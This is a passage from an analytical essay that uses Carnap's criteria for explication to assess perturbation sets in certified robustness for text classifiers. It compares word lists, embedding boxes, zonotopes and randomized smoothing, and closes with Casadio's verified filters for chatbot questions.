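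Even typing errors lack a standard definition. Huang and colleagues let every letter change, but only into one particular neighbour on the keyboard. Casadio lets a letter change into any adjacent one, but never changes a word's first or last letter or any word shorter than three letters. With one error, Huang and colleagues' rule gives exactly five misspellings of "robot". Two of them change the first or last letter, so they cannot occur under Casadio's rule. Casadio's rule also allows misspellings that Huang and colleagues' rule excludes.

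Tran's catalogue addresses this problem with 68 named alterations in eleven families, such as changes to words, characters or formatting. Each alteration has a fixed definition and a stated list of options. The user supplies a text, the name of an alteration, any options and a seed, a number that determines the random choices. Tran ran the alterations that do not need a language model twenty times with each of five seeds, and repeats with the same seed always gave identical output. Researchers who use the same entry in different studies can therefore be sure that they are making the same change.

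The catalogue has separate entries for simple typing errors, for errors modelled on how people mistype, and for errors that a language model writes. Results that a study reports for "typos" could refer to any of these.

Each request to the catalogue returns one altered text, so a researcher who wants a set must specify which seeds and options to include. If the set allows combinations, the order matters too. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but reversing the order gives "Helloworld".

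Standard names also leave open whether an alteration preserves meaning, even though users of the catalogue can know exactly what they did to a text. Tran's judge accepted every formatting change but only 74% of word changes, and these rates come from only six original texts. Tran does not propose a single threshold for all families, because a misspelling and a paraphrase preserve meaning in different senses.

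### Counting what a definition contains

Carnap measured the simplicity of a concept by the form of its definition and of the laws that connect it with other concepts. He gave simplicity less weight than the other criteria, noting that scientists use many complicated concepts to good effect. It matters mainly when several candidates meet the other criteria about equally well, and scientists then usually choose the simplest.

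Some perturbation sets have very short definitions. A rule that lets any words change, up to a limit, needs only one number, and so does a cube around a given embedding. A box in 30 dimensions needs 60 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each dimension. The rule for word lists fits on one line, but the lists can have up to 400,000 entries if there are 50,000 words with up to eight substitutes each.

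Whether a set defined by a language-model judge is simple depends on what counts as part of its definition. The rule is one sentence, "A text belongs to the set if the model accepts it," but the model Tran used has about 70 billion weights. If the weights count, this is by far the most complicated of the sets. Carnap's phrase "the simplicity of the form of its definition" suggests counting only the sentence. But on that reading, one could make any definition simple by giving its complicated part a name.

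The laws vary in simplicity even when the sets have the same form. Bouri and colleagues limit how far a network's output can move by bounding its slope and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. One of their networks reads each word through a unit with 428 inputs. For each output of that unit, the bound needs 428 limits on slope and 428², or 183,184, on curvature. *SAFER* also replaces words from lists, but its bound depends on a single number for each text, calculated from how much the lists of neighbouring words overlap. A simply defined set can therefore have complicated laws, which a researcher may accept because they give a tighter bound.

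### Does simplicity come first in certification?

Carnap put simplicity last, but it seems to come first in certification, because the tools can handle only certain shapes. Besides boxes and convex hulls, Casadio considers zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving limited distances along fixed directions. In a plane, two directions give a parallelogram, so a zonotope can fit a slanting group of points more closely than an upright box can.

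The table gives Casadio's formulas for the amount of computation needed to construct each shape, where m is the number of dimensions and p is the number of points (or, for a zonotope, directions). The last column applies these formulas to 30 dimensions and 68 points, the average per cluster when Casadio divides 3,400 questions into 50 clusters.

| Shape | Cost grows with | m = 30, p = 68 |
|---|---|---|
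| Box | m | 30 |
| Zonotope | m × p | 2,040 |
| Convex hull | p^(m/2) | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

These are growth rates rather than exact counts of steps. The figure for a box assumes that its bounds are already known, since finding them means looking at every point. The formula for the hull describes the worst case and greatly overestimates the steps needed for a handful of sentences. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, it gives nearly five trillion steps, but seven points span at most six dimensions, and within those it gives only 7³, or 343. Such a hull would still be of little use because it has no thickness in the other 24 dimensions, so a new rewording would almost never fall inside it.

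Casadio reports that all verifiers accept boxes, while most of the leading ones do not accept zonotopes. Casadio could also have used ellipsoids, but chose boxes because they are more efficient to compute. Jia and colleagues train an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings so that a box fits more tightly around each word's substitutes.

Ease of computation comes first in these cases, which is not quite what Carnap meant by simplicity. A convex hull can be defined in one line and still be extremely hard to compute. The shape's purpose also matters. When the box is only a tool of proof, as it is for Jia and colleagues, a loose box means losing some certificates but leaves the set unchanged. When the box defines the set, as in Casadio's work, the verifier's limits partly determine what counts as a rewording.

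Several methods use more complicated shapes. Cert-RNN and DeepT calculate with zonotopes, and the verifier CORA accepts zonotopes as input. By Casadio's account, however, Cert-RNN and DeepT both start from a plain ball around an embedding, so the set is still simple to define even though the proof is complex. Casadio also describes Huang and colleagues as using a convex hull. This can be practical because a weighted sum of a point's coordinates always reaches its largest value over a hull at one of the corners, so a program can bound the sum by checking only the corners.

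Casadio's results are evidence against always choosing the simplest definition. Specifying a box around word-level variants takes 60 numbers, while specifying a cube of a given size takes only its centre. The boxes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN, verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. The boxes also contained more of the generated variants, 47.67% against 38.47%. Casadio therefore favours the more complicated definition, but only among shapes that the verifiers can handle.

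*SAFER* does not use shapes. It needs only the classifier's predictions on randomly altered texts, so it works with large networks whatever their internal structure, and it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB reviews with the language model BERT. But its proof relies on a simple form of set. Each word has to vary independently, and the lists used for the random copies have to be the same size for a word and all its synonyms. *SAFER* meets the second condition by following chains of synonyms, so that all the words in a linked group can reach one another and have equally long lists. It has no comparable way to include a rewording with a different number of words.

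## What can be proved with the sets?

Under Carnap's third criterion, fruitfulness, an exact concept should help people state many universal truths. Taken literally, perturbation sets meet this criterion easily, because a certificate is a universal statement about every text in S(x). Jia and colleagues computed 742 certificates for a single network from 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

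This count is generous, though. Carnap valued the zoologists' concept of fish because it let them connect being a fish with many other properties, but each certificate concerns only one network and one text. It is fairer to ask which features of a set make the proofs possible, and whether the results predict anything outside the set.

### Adding up the worst cases

A toy classifier labels a film review positive when its word scores add up to more than zero. In the review "Wonderful though slow", each word has one substitute.

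| Original word | Score | Substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 2.0 | good | 1.2 |
| though | 0.3 | but | −0.1 |
| slow | −0.5 | sluggish | −0.9 |

The original review scores 1.8, and the set contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts. Adding the lower score from each row gives 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, the total for "Good but sluggish". This is the lowest total in the set, and it is above zero, so the classifier labels all eight texts positive. The proof needs only six numbers. With n words and k options for each, it would need n × k numbers to cover kⁿ texts.

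The shortcut works because choosing one word affects neither the options nor the scores at the other positions. Suppose an editor removes "Good but sluggish" from the set as too faint to count as a rewording. The lowest total among the other seven texts is 0.6, but adding the lower score at each position still gives 0.2. If the classifier required a total above 0.4, all seven texts would pass, but the shortcut would fail to certify them. Robustness can therefore be harder to prove for a set that matches readers' judgements better.

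A limit on the number of changes does not cause this problem, because sorting the reductions and subtracting the largest ones, up to the limit, gives the lowest possible total. The three substitutions lower the total by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. With at most one change, the lowest possible total is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, and with at most two it is 0.6.

### Carrying ranges through a network

Real networks pass their sums through nonlinear units. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the smallest and largest value at each point in a network, gives exact bounds for a single ReLU. If the input lies between −0.6 and 1.8, the output lies between 0 and 1.8.

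The trouble starts when a later layer combines two units that depend on the same words. Let s be the toy classifier's total, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8, and suppose a network computes

A = ReLU(s), B = ReLU(s − 1), output = A − B.

A then ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and B from 0 to 0.8. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest output by subtracting the largest B from the smallest A. This gives −0.6, so it cannot certify the review. But no text produces that combination. A is 0.2 only for "Good but sluggish", where B is 0, and B is 0.8 only for the original review, where A is 1.8. The eight actual outputs all lie between 0.2 and 1.

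The bounds loosen because A and B have separate ranges even though the two rise together. The next layer starts from a range that is already too wide, so the error can grow. Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their weaker results with LSTMs, which read a text word by word and so apply many operations in a row. Their best LSTM had a certified accuracy of 63.0% on IMDB film reviews, compared with 74.2% for a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words.

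Researchers compensate by training networks to be easier to certify. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the ordinary error and the largest error that the ranges allow. They begin with small boxes around each word and gradually enlarge them, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Without their extra layer for rearranging the word embeddings, no convolutional network got above 52.2% on their development reviews. Training for certification lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

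Huang and colleagues allow only a few changes per text. They need a shape other than a box, because a box around all the texts with one changed word would also contain texts in which every word has changed. They take the points for the original text and all texts with one change, and stretch the shape formed by these points away from the original. With a limit of two changes, they double each point's distance from the original. The shape then contains every text with two changes, because each lies halfway between two of the stretched points.

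How closely the word embeddings group synonyms affects how often this proof succeeds. When Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary embeddings with counter-fitted ones, the number of texts they could verify rose by up to 33.2%. With synonyms closer together, the shape around the substitutes was smaller and the ranges started out narrower.

### Voting over random substitutes

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a network's answers on randomly altered copies of a text, which avoids tracking ranges of values through the network. Any certificate applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single text.

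*SAFER* makes randomized copies of a text by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 words. Suppose someone changes "wonderful" to "superb" before the program makes its copies. If the lists for the two words share 95 of 100 entries, the program can match up the random choices so that both texts get the same replacement for that word 95% of the time. Whenever all the replacements match, the two copies are identical, so the network gives them the same label.

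For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its list and the list of any permitted synonym. If every word may change, the share of votes for any label can shift by at most

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The certificate holds if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2Q, since the winner can lose up to Q and the runner-up can gain up to Q. In a twenty-word review, suppose three words have overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9 and the rest have overlaps of 1. Q is then about 0.19, so the winner needs a lead of more than about 0.38, and a vote of 80% to 20% is enough. If all twenty words had overlaps of 0.95, Q would be about 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not secure a certificate.

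This explains why *SAFER* follows chains of synonyms when it builds the random lists. If a linked group has at most 100 words, they all share the same list and add nothing to Q. Ignoring differences in meaning within a group therefore helps the proof. Longer lists overlap more but also distort the text more. A convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 65.58% with a limit of 20 words per list to 81.16% with 100, then fell to 65.13% with 1,000. By then, accuracy on unaltered reviews had dropped from about 88% to 67.54%.

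*SAFER* also proves that the bound is the tightest possible given only the vote shares, because some classifier with those shares reaches it. In practice, *SAFER* estimates the shares from a sample, so each certificate holds with a stated high probability.

A related guarantee is adapted from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's record. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) treats a text as a database and each word as a record. Its method, WordDP, averages the network's scores over random variants of the text so that a permitted change can multiply or divide a label's average score by at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. The certificate requires the winning score to be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With two labels, the winner needs about 73%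 of the total score for ε = 0.5 and about 95% for ε = 1.5. Almost no film reviews in the paper's experiments qualified at ε = 1.5.

The proof assumes that every word on a synonym list has that same list as its own. The paper calls this symmetry, but the condition is stronger because it also requires synonymy to be transitive. Real lists of near-synonyms fail it, since nearness is not transitive.

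### Voting over hidden words

Another way to vote needs no synonyms at all. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide most of the words in each copy. Suppose a text has h words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and an attacker has changed d words. A copy that shows none of the changed words is unaffected, and the probability that at least one is visible is

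Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most Δ.

The stories in AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, average 43 words, so hiding 90% of the words leaves about four visible. With five changed words, Δ is about 0.40, so a label that wins more than 90% of the votes keeps its majority whatever the five new words are. Voting over such small fragments still gives the right topic for 91.1% of stories.

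Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by multiplying Δ by β, the probability that a copy of the original gets the winning label when at least one of the positions in question is visible. This is sound for any given set of positions. But a certificate has to cover every set, and they estimate β as an average over random sets, then approximate it by the winning label's overall share. An attacker would choose the most informative words, and copies that show those words are probably more likely than average to get the right label. The approximation may therefore be too low for the sets an attacker would choose.

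Using an estimated β instead of β = 1, which is always safe, can change the result. If 87% of a 43-word story's copies get the right label, the formula certifies the story against five changed words with β = 0.87, but only four with β = 1. The headline result, that over half of AG News stories keep their label under any change to five words, depends on the estimated β.

Zeng and colleagues define an attack as a small change that readers would barely notice, but their proof never uses that condition, so it also covers changes that reverse the meaning. The same holds for *CluCERT*. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the text is after a program refills the gaps. A smaller γ gives more certificates, so someone has to show that it is small. They also take the vote within the largest cluster of copies, which is a further problem because a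 changed text might have a different largest cluster, and a bound on the full vote does not automatically apply to a vote within clusters.

Smoothing can cover some rewordings that word lists leave out. *Text-CRS* pads every text to a fixed length and describes each change as a rearrangement of positions combined with a change to the embeddings. It then uses a different kind of random noise for each of four operations: substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. Proofs can therefore cover more than one-for-one substitution, but each new operation needed its own theorem.

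### Bounding the slope

Bouri and Saoud went back to the inside of the network in 2025. They calculate a limit M on how steeply an output can change with each input number. If a substitution moves the input numbers by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the output moves by at most

M₁|δ₁| + M₂|δ₂| + …

For instance, suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit change in one number and by at most 2 per unit change in another. If the two numbers move by 0.1 and 0.2, the output moves by at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. Training then penalises large values of these limits.

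In 2026, Bouri and colleagues added a second sum for curvature and described the result as a tighter guarantee. It cannot be tighter for a given network, because the first sum is already a valid limit and the second is never negative. Any benefit has to come from training, if penalising curvature produces networks with smaller slopes. Both papers derive their formulas for one layer or one step of a network, so a full certificate would have to track the change through the remaining steps.

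### The results from 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main figures in date order, with the perturbation set used for each. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews.

| Year and source | Permitted changes | Test texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Jia and colleagues | Every word, from up to eight counter-fitted neighbours that fit the context | IMDB | 74.2% certified accuracy |
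| 2019, Huang and colleagues | Up to three words, from a paraphrase database | SST | 76.5% correct on every variant |
| 2020, *SAFER* | Every word, from all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | IMDB | 87.35% certified accuracy with BERT |
| 2023, Zeng and colleagues | Any change to up to five words | AG News | Over half of texts, using an estimated β |
| 2023, *Text-CRS* | Substitution, reordering, insertion or deletion | AG News, Amazon and IMDB | 81.7% average certified accuracy |
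| 2025, Bouri and Saoud | Every word, from up to eight near neighbours | IMDB | 84.3% accuracy under one attack |
| 2026, Bouri and colleagues | Every word, from up to eight near neighbours | Yahoo! Answers | 90.7% accuracy under one attack, among texts labelled correctly beforehand |

The 84.3% and 90.7% figures each measure accuracy under one attack, although the papers call them certified. Huang and colleagues measured how much an attack can miss. In their test with up to three typing errors, a network trained on adversarial examples kept the right label on 74.9% of SST sentences under attack, but on 25.8% when they checked every variant.

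The synonym sets were also small enough for every variant to be checked, because no SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants. The 76.5% is therefore an exact count and does not depend on interval bounds.

The results in the column, from 74.2% to 90.7%, are for different perturbation sets, so they can't be read as steady progress. Two sets can be ranked by difficulty only if one contains the other. For example, a classifier that keeps its label under any change to five words also keeps it when any five words are replaced with listed synonyms. The sets of Jia and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues overlap, but neither contains the other. Only the first allows six words to be replaced with listed synonyms at once, and only the second allows "wonderful" to be replaced with "carburettor".

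Certified accuracy also depends on the task. On a collection split evenly between positive and negative reviews, a program that labels everything positive has a certified accuracy of 50% over any set. With ten equally common topics, giving every text the same label yields 10%. Using the same method and the same kind of set with a convolutional network, *SAFER* reached 81.16% on IMDB and 24.92% on Amazon reviews.

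Comparisons within one experiment are safer. On the lists in *SAFER*, the method of Jia and colleagues scored 79.74%, and smoothing with the same type of network scored 81.16%. Most of the further rise to 87.35% came from switching to BERT.

### Does a certificate predict anything outside its set?

Wang, Tang and colleagues tested certified texts against PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Their method builds the certified lists from GloVe embeddings, so the attack can use words the certificate does not cover. At the best settings, 97.2% of certified film reviews kept the right label, but only 71.9% of certified AG News stories did. For texts certified by *SAFER*, the figures were 72.7% and 64.7%.

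If the attack had stayed within the certified sets, valid certificates would have prevented nearly all of these failures. Either the attack often used words outside the sets, or some certificates are invalid, perhaps because the lists break the assumption about shared synonyms. The published figures do not show which explanation is correct.

A defence with no certificate did better on the news stories. It trains a network on random mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, and its accuracy under attack was 90.9%. That figure is more impressive because it isn't restricted to texts with certificates, but it comes from a separate report whose test conditions may have differed.

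When Wang, Tang and colleagues raised ε, fewer texts received a certificate, but a larger share of the certified texts survived this attack. This may partly be a selection effect, because a stricter condition leaves only the texts on which the network was most confident.

The experiments by Zeng and colleagues support certificates more strongly, once one allows for a weakness in the attacks. They compared a version that hides 5% of the words, and can certify almost no changes, with the version that hides 90%. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, a synonym attack that checks the classifier's scores as it tries changes.

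| Words hidden | Counting votes | Averaging the network's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 51.9% | 47.3% |

With votes, the version that has almost no certificates looks more robust. Zeng and colleagues explain that copies with only 5% of their words hidden nearly always get the same label. The attack changes one word at a time, and because the vote doesn't change, there is nothing to guide its next step. Averaged scores do show the small effects of these changes, and most of the apparent robustness disappears. *SAFER* shows a similar drop, from 78.6% to 26.1%.

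When they averaged the scores, accuracy under attack and the number of changes they could certify both generally rose with the share of hidden words. So certificates predicted resistance to outside attacks among versions of one method on one collection of texts. That is some evidence of a wider connection, but it falls well short of establishing one for classifiers in general. Both tests used attack programs rather than rewordings written by people, which change length and word order in ways that most of these sets exclude.

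### Laws about shapes and laws about language

Most of the theorems behind the certificates hold for any text, and some hold for any classifier, so they are more general than the certificates themselves. They satisfy the part of Carnap's criterion that concerns logical concepts. But they are about products of lists and counting positions. Scrambling the vocabulary so that the substitutes for "wonderful" were "Tuesday" and "carburettor" would reduce the number of certified texts, but it would not invalidate any proof. Interval bound propagation would still give valid bounds, and the overlap theorem in *SAFER* would still hold as long as the random lists stayed equally long.

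The set is therefore fruitful because of its form, and any other set of the same form would serve as well. By contrast, the general truths about the zoologists' concept of fish depended on which animals it included, and they would not have held if those animals had been replaced arbitrarily.

The sets that ignore meaning have produced the closest thing to a law about language. Zeng and colleagues could hide 90% of a news story and still identify its topic, but at the same rate their classifier of film-review sentences did no better than guessing. They could certify over half of the review sentences against two changed words at most, and only by hiding 70% or 80% of each sentence. They reason that a story contains many words related to its topic, while a reviewer's opinion may rest on one or two. Consistent with this, longer news stories withstood attacks better than shorter ones, but longer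 review sentences did not. The evidence is limited to two collections and one method, but the claim connects the perturbation set with how information is spread over a text's words, and other researchers could test it on new tasks.

Paraphrase sets have no simple form that would shorten a proof, so the classifier has to be run on every paraphrase in the list. But sorting the paraphrases by kind, such as passive sentences or formal wording, can show which changes most often alter a classifier's answer and whether the pattern recurs in other models. Regions around embeddings do allow proofs, but mostly about points that match no sentence. Word lists and limits on the number of changes are the most fruitful sets for proof. Sorted paraphrases are more likely to yield generalisations about how people reword things, but nobody yet has a comparable theorem for them.

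## How do the four criteria trade off?

Word lists make proofs short but leave out most ordinary rewordings. Paraphrase lists contain better rewordings, but a program has to check them one text at a time. This conflict between similarity and fruitfulness may be unavoidable or may come from the limits of today's tools.

### Can a concept be both faithful and informative?

Some philosophers argue that fruitfulness and similarity unavoidably conflict. A fruitful explicatum helps people discover things they could not have found with the old concept, so it has to differ from the old concept in some way, but similarity requires the two to match. These philosophers call this conflict the paradox of adequate formalization.

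The tension between the criteria resembles an older puzzle, the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised in 1942. If "brother" and "male sibling" are the same concept, then learning that a brother is a male sibling should be no more informative than learning that a brother is a brother. If they are different concepts, the analysis is wrong. Carnap knew this puzzle and avoided it by asking for similarity instead of identity.

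"Paradox" seems too strong a word once the new concept only has to be similar to the old one, not identical. The new concept can match the old one where people need it to and differ elsewhere, as the zoologists' concept of fish still covers herring but not whales. Brun also notes that an explicatum can be fruitful even if it is synonymous with the old concept, because explicit rules connect it to the other concepts of a theory. New knowledge therefore does not always require the two concepts to cover different things.

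The argument fits perturbation sets even less well. Suppose someone could define a set S(x) containing exactly the texts that careful readers accept as rewordings of x. A certificate for that set would be very informative, since nobody knows in advance how a classifier labels all those texts. But it would be hard to prove anything about a set with such an irregular shape.

### What is exactness good for?

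The same philosophers value exactness only as a means to fruitfulness. Their main evidence comes from statistical prediction rules, which are simple formulas fitted to past data. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared such rules with the predictions of trained professionals. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. The counsellors also had each student's school grades, several aptitude test results and a four-page personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one aptitude test, but it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. In later research, formulas were more accurate than experts in about 60% of comparisons and equally accurate in the rest.

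A formula always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas expert radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on different days contradict their earlier verdict about 20% of the time. But a formula with badly chosen inputs would be just as consistent and much less useful. Likewise, a word list that allows "relocated" as a substitute for "moved" will make that mistake every time.

Exactness is harder to turn into reliability for perturbation sets than it is in Meehl's examples. If a formula predicts grades, its designers can check it against the real grades at the end of the year and correct it. The only test for a perturbation set is what readers say about its members, and readers disagree.

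Brun concludes that there are no exact rules for balancing the criteria, or for deciding when an explicatum meets one of them well enough. We also cannot assume that fruitfulness outweighs every other advantage a theory might have. Much also depends on the theory around the new concept. For a certificate, the surroundings include the network and the program that searches for a proof, so the same perturbation set can be fruitful with one program and nearly useless with another.

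### Small regions are easy to verify but nearly empty

Casadio measured this conflict on two filters for chatbots. One recognises questions about whether the chatbot is human, which recent laws require it to answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. For the regions around known questions, Casadio reported two percentages:

- **Verifiability** is the share of regions in which a program can prove that the network labels every point correctly.
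- **Generalisability** is the share of a collection of altered sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one region.

Verifiability measures one part of Carnap's fruitfulness, because each verified region yields a universal statement. Generalisability is a rough substitute for his criterion of similarity. The table gives both measures for three kinds of region, with ERAN as the verifier and networks that had no special training. Each cube extends a distance ε in every direction. The single box surrounds all the questions of the relevant class, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other class.

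| Region | Robot questions: verifiability | Robot questions: generalisability | Medical questions: verifiability | Medical questions: generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One trimmed box | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Verifiability falls as generalisability rises, and the figures also show why Brun's point about weighing matters. If we rank the two sizes of cube on the medical questions by averaging the two percentages, the small cubes score 49.0% and the large ones 16.7%, so the small cubes rank higher even though they contain almost no new sentences. If we multiply the percentages instead, the ranking reverses, with the small cubes scoring 0.09% and the large ones 1.4%. Multiplying is easier to justify because the product estimates the share of altered sentences that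 lie in a verified region, provided that verified and unverified regions contain similar numbers of these sentences. But someone who cares mainly about the original questions and tiny changes to them could reasonably prefer the small cubes.

Generalisability is a weak measure of similarity, because all the altered sentences used to test the regions came from programs rather than people. The robot questions had five kinds of typing error and six kinds of word change, but no rewritten sentences. One word change turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?" The medical collection also includes rewrites by the language model Polyjuice.

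The measure also assumes that each altered sentence keeps its meaning. The published list of changes for the medical questions includes negation, although Casadio elsewhere reports leaving it out. If the list is right, a region could score higher because it contains a sentence that denies the original symptom.

### How much of the conflict is technical?

A better verifier or a better-trained network can raise verifiability without changing the regions. Generalisability then stays the same, since it depends only on the regions and the altered sentences. Casadio's results for the medical questions show how large this effect is. The boxes in the table surround each question and its Polyjuice variants, and Marabou is a more precise verifier than ERAN.

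| Region | ERAN, ordinary training | Marabou, ordinary training | Marabou, robust training | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 50.09% | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

In robust training, a program repeatedly searches each region for points that the network handles badly and trains the network on them. The figures in the robust training column come from networks trained on the same kind of region as the one verified. Simply adding Polyjuice variants to the training data had the opposite effect, lowering the share of boxes that Marabou verified from 61.57% to 38.22%.

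The boxes do better than the cubes in every column, so we can prefer them without deciding how to weigh the criteria. ERAN verifies ten times as many boxes as cubes, even though a box has on average about 200 times the volume of a cube. The boxes gain almost nothing in generalisability, however, since they contain only 28 more of the altered sentences than the cubes.

A third verifier, αβ-CROWN, raised the share of verified boxes from 82.24% to 88.41% on the same network. Marabou therefore failed on at least 6% of the boxes because of its own limits, not because of faults in the network. Some of the remaining failures may be real faults in the network, but at points in the box that don't correspond to any sentence.

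The shape of the regions also affects how many can be verified. The verifier CORA proved 55.73% of the regions when they were zonotopes and 29.10% when they were boxes. CORA is less precise than Marabou, so it still proved a smaller share with zonotopes than Marabou did with boxes. Casadio expects that the stronger verifiers would prove even more regions if they supported zonotopes.

Changing the definition can also improve both measures at once. In a later experiment, Casadio drew boxes around typing errors, word changes and rewrites by the language model Vicuna. Discarding variants whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original made the boxes smaller. On the robot questions, the share of verified boxes rose from 15.92% to 21.89%, and the share of altered sentences inside verified boxes rose from 19.00% to 21.65%. On the medical questions, the share of verified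 boxes rose from 70.61% to 73.47%, and the share of altered sentences inside them rose from 70.05% to 70.60%.

The medical figures of about 70% probably overstate how well the boxes cover new wordings. The 15,530 altered sentences in this test match, in number and kind, the ones Casadio generated to draw the boxes, and each box contains its own variants by construction. If the two sets are the same, the share of sentences inside verified boxes has to be close to the share of boxes that Marabou verified, regardless of how well the boxes cover new sentences. Before filtering, the two shares are almost equal, at 70.05% and 70.61%.

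Robust training has a drawback too. In this later experiment, it raised the share of verified boxes for the robot questions from 2.56% to 15.92%. It also raised recall, the share of questions about the chatbot's identity that the filter catches, from 91.29% to 98.63%. But precision, the share of flagged questions that really are about identity, fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. The network became easier to verify partly by flagging more questions, which may be acceptable for this filter but might not be for other classifiers. On the medical questions, precision fell by only about two percentage points.

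The embedding model also affects the result. With a small model based on BERT, Marabou verified 70.61% of the medical boxes after robust training. With two larger models based on GPT, it verified no more than 24.92%.

Part of the conflict is technical, but better tools have not removed it. Even αβ-CROWN can handle only networks with up to tens of millions of parameters, while BERT has about 110 million and current language models have far more. Casadio's networks have about ten thousand, and the proofs cover only the steps after the embedding model has turned a sentence into numbers. Casadio therefore proposes placing a small verified filter in front of a large language model instead of verifying the large model.

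### How can a verified region contain another meaning?

The verifier checks only the network that labels the embeddings, so a proof can be valid even if the region also contains sentences with a different meaning.

Such sentences can enter a region because the embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together, or because one of the variants used to draw the box already has a different meaning. To illustrate the second case, suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that a question and its good variants lay between 0.2 and 0.4 in both dimensions. One bad variant at (0.8, 0.8) would extend the box to 0.8 in each dimension and make its area nine times larger. Any sentence in the added space would then be included in the region.

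Casadio defines embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of another class. The worst case was 3 of the 3,400 regions for the robot questions, or 0.09%. But only verified regions count towards the 3, and Marabou had verified about 744, so the rate among verified regions was about 0.4%. Of the 40,270 altered sentences from the other class, 101 fell inside a verified region, including "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" The medical regions contained none of the 12,709 sentences tested.

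These low rates are good evidence that the regions seldom mix the two labels, at least for sentences like those tested. They are much weaker evidence that the sentences in a region share a meaning. Two medical questions have the same label even if they ask different things, so a region around "How long will I be contagious?" could contain "How many years will I be contagious?" without this counting as an error. A filter that only needs to recognise medical questions should treat the two alike, but for a system that answers them, the second question would be a false member.

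### Why can a better set be harder to prove things about?

Word lists lead to a similar conflict. In the definitions used by Bouri and Saoud and by Bouri and colleagues, each word can change to anything on its own list, regardless of changes to the other words. This independence lets a program add up the worst case for each word, as in the toy classifier that gives every word a score.

In "watch this film", for example, "see" can replace "watch" and "picture" can replace "film", but the two swaps clash. The set has four members:

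- watch this film
- see this film
- watch this picture
- see this picture

Removing "see this picture" would bring the set closer to what readers accept, but no pair of separate substitution lists can produce exactly the other three wordings. If "see" is on the first list and "picture" is on the second, the set includes "see this picture". The designer can accept this false member, or delete one of the two substitutes and lose a good rewording.

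The context filter that Jia and colleagues use tests each substitute alongside the original neighbouring words, so it can't reject two substitutes that clash only when they appear together.

If a filter ruled out some combinations of words, the choices at each position would no longer be independent, so adding the lowest score for each word might no longer give the true minimum. The extra work of finding it depends on which words can clash. Suppose only neighbouring words can, and a twenty-word review has six options at each position. A program can then work from left to right, keeping the lowest total for each possible last word. It considers 19 × 6², or 684, pairs of neighbouring options, compared with looking up 120 scores when the choices are independent.

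If any two substitutions can clash, no matter how far apart the words are, the program has to find the best combination without a clash. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

For real networks, interval bound propagation would certify exactly the same texts with such a filter as without it. "See" still appears in "see this film", and "picture" still appears in "watch this picture", so removing "see this picture" leaves the range for each word unchanged.

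Researchers could still define the set with the filter but prove robustness over the larger, unfiltered set, because any certificate for the larger set also covers the smaller one. They would lose certificates only where the proof fails because of a text that the filter removes.

### How does each kind of set score?

The table below scores each kind of set for one purpose, which is to assure a user that ordinary rewording will not change a classifier's label. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they could change for another purpose. For instance, a researcher comparing two training methods would care less about similarity. The row for limited changes of any kind includes the method of Wang and colleagues.

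| Kind of set | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | Low: the number of words is fixed, and many substitutes have the wrong sense | High: one lookup per word decides membership | High: independent lists let a program bound huge sets word by word | Medium: the rule is short, but the lists can be very long |
| Word lists with a limit | Low to medium: fewer errors build up, but the number of words is still fixed | High: membership needs only lookups and a count | High: some sets are small enough to check in full | Medium: the rule adds one number to the same long lists |
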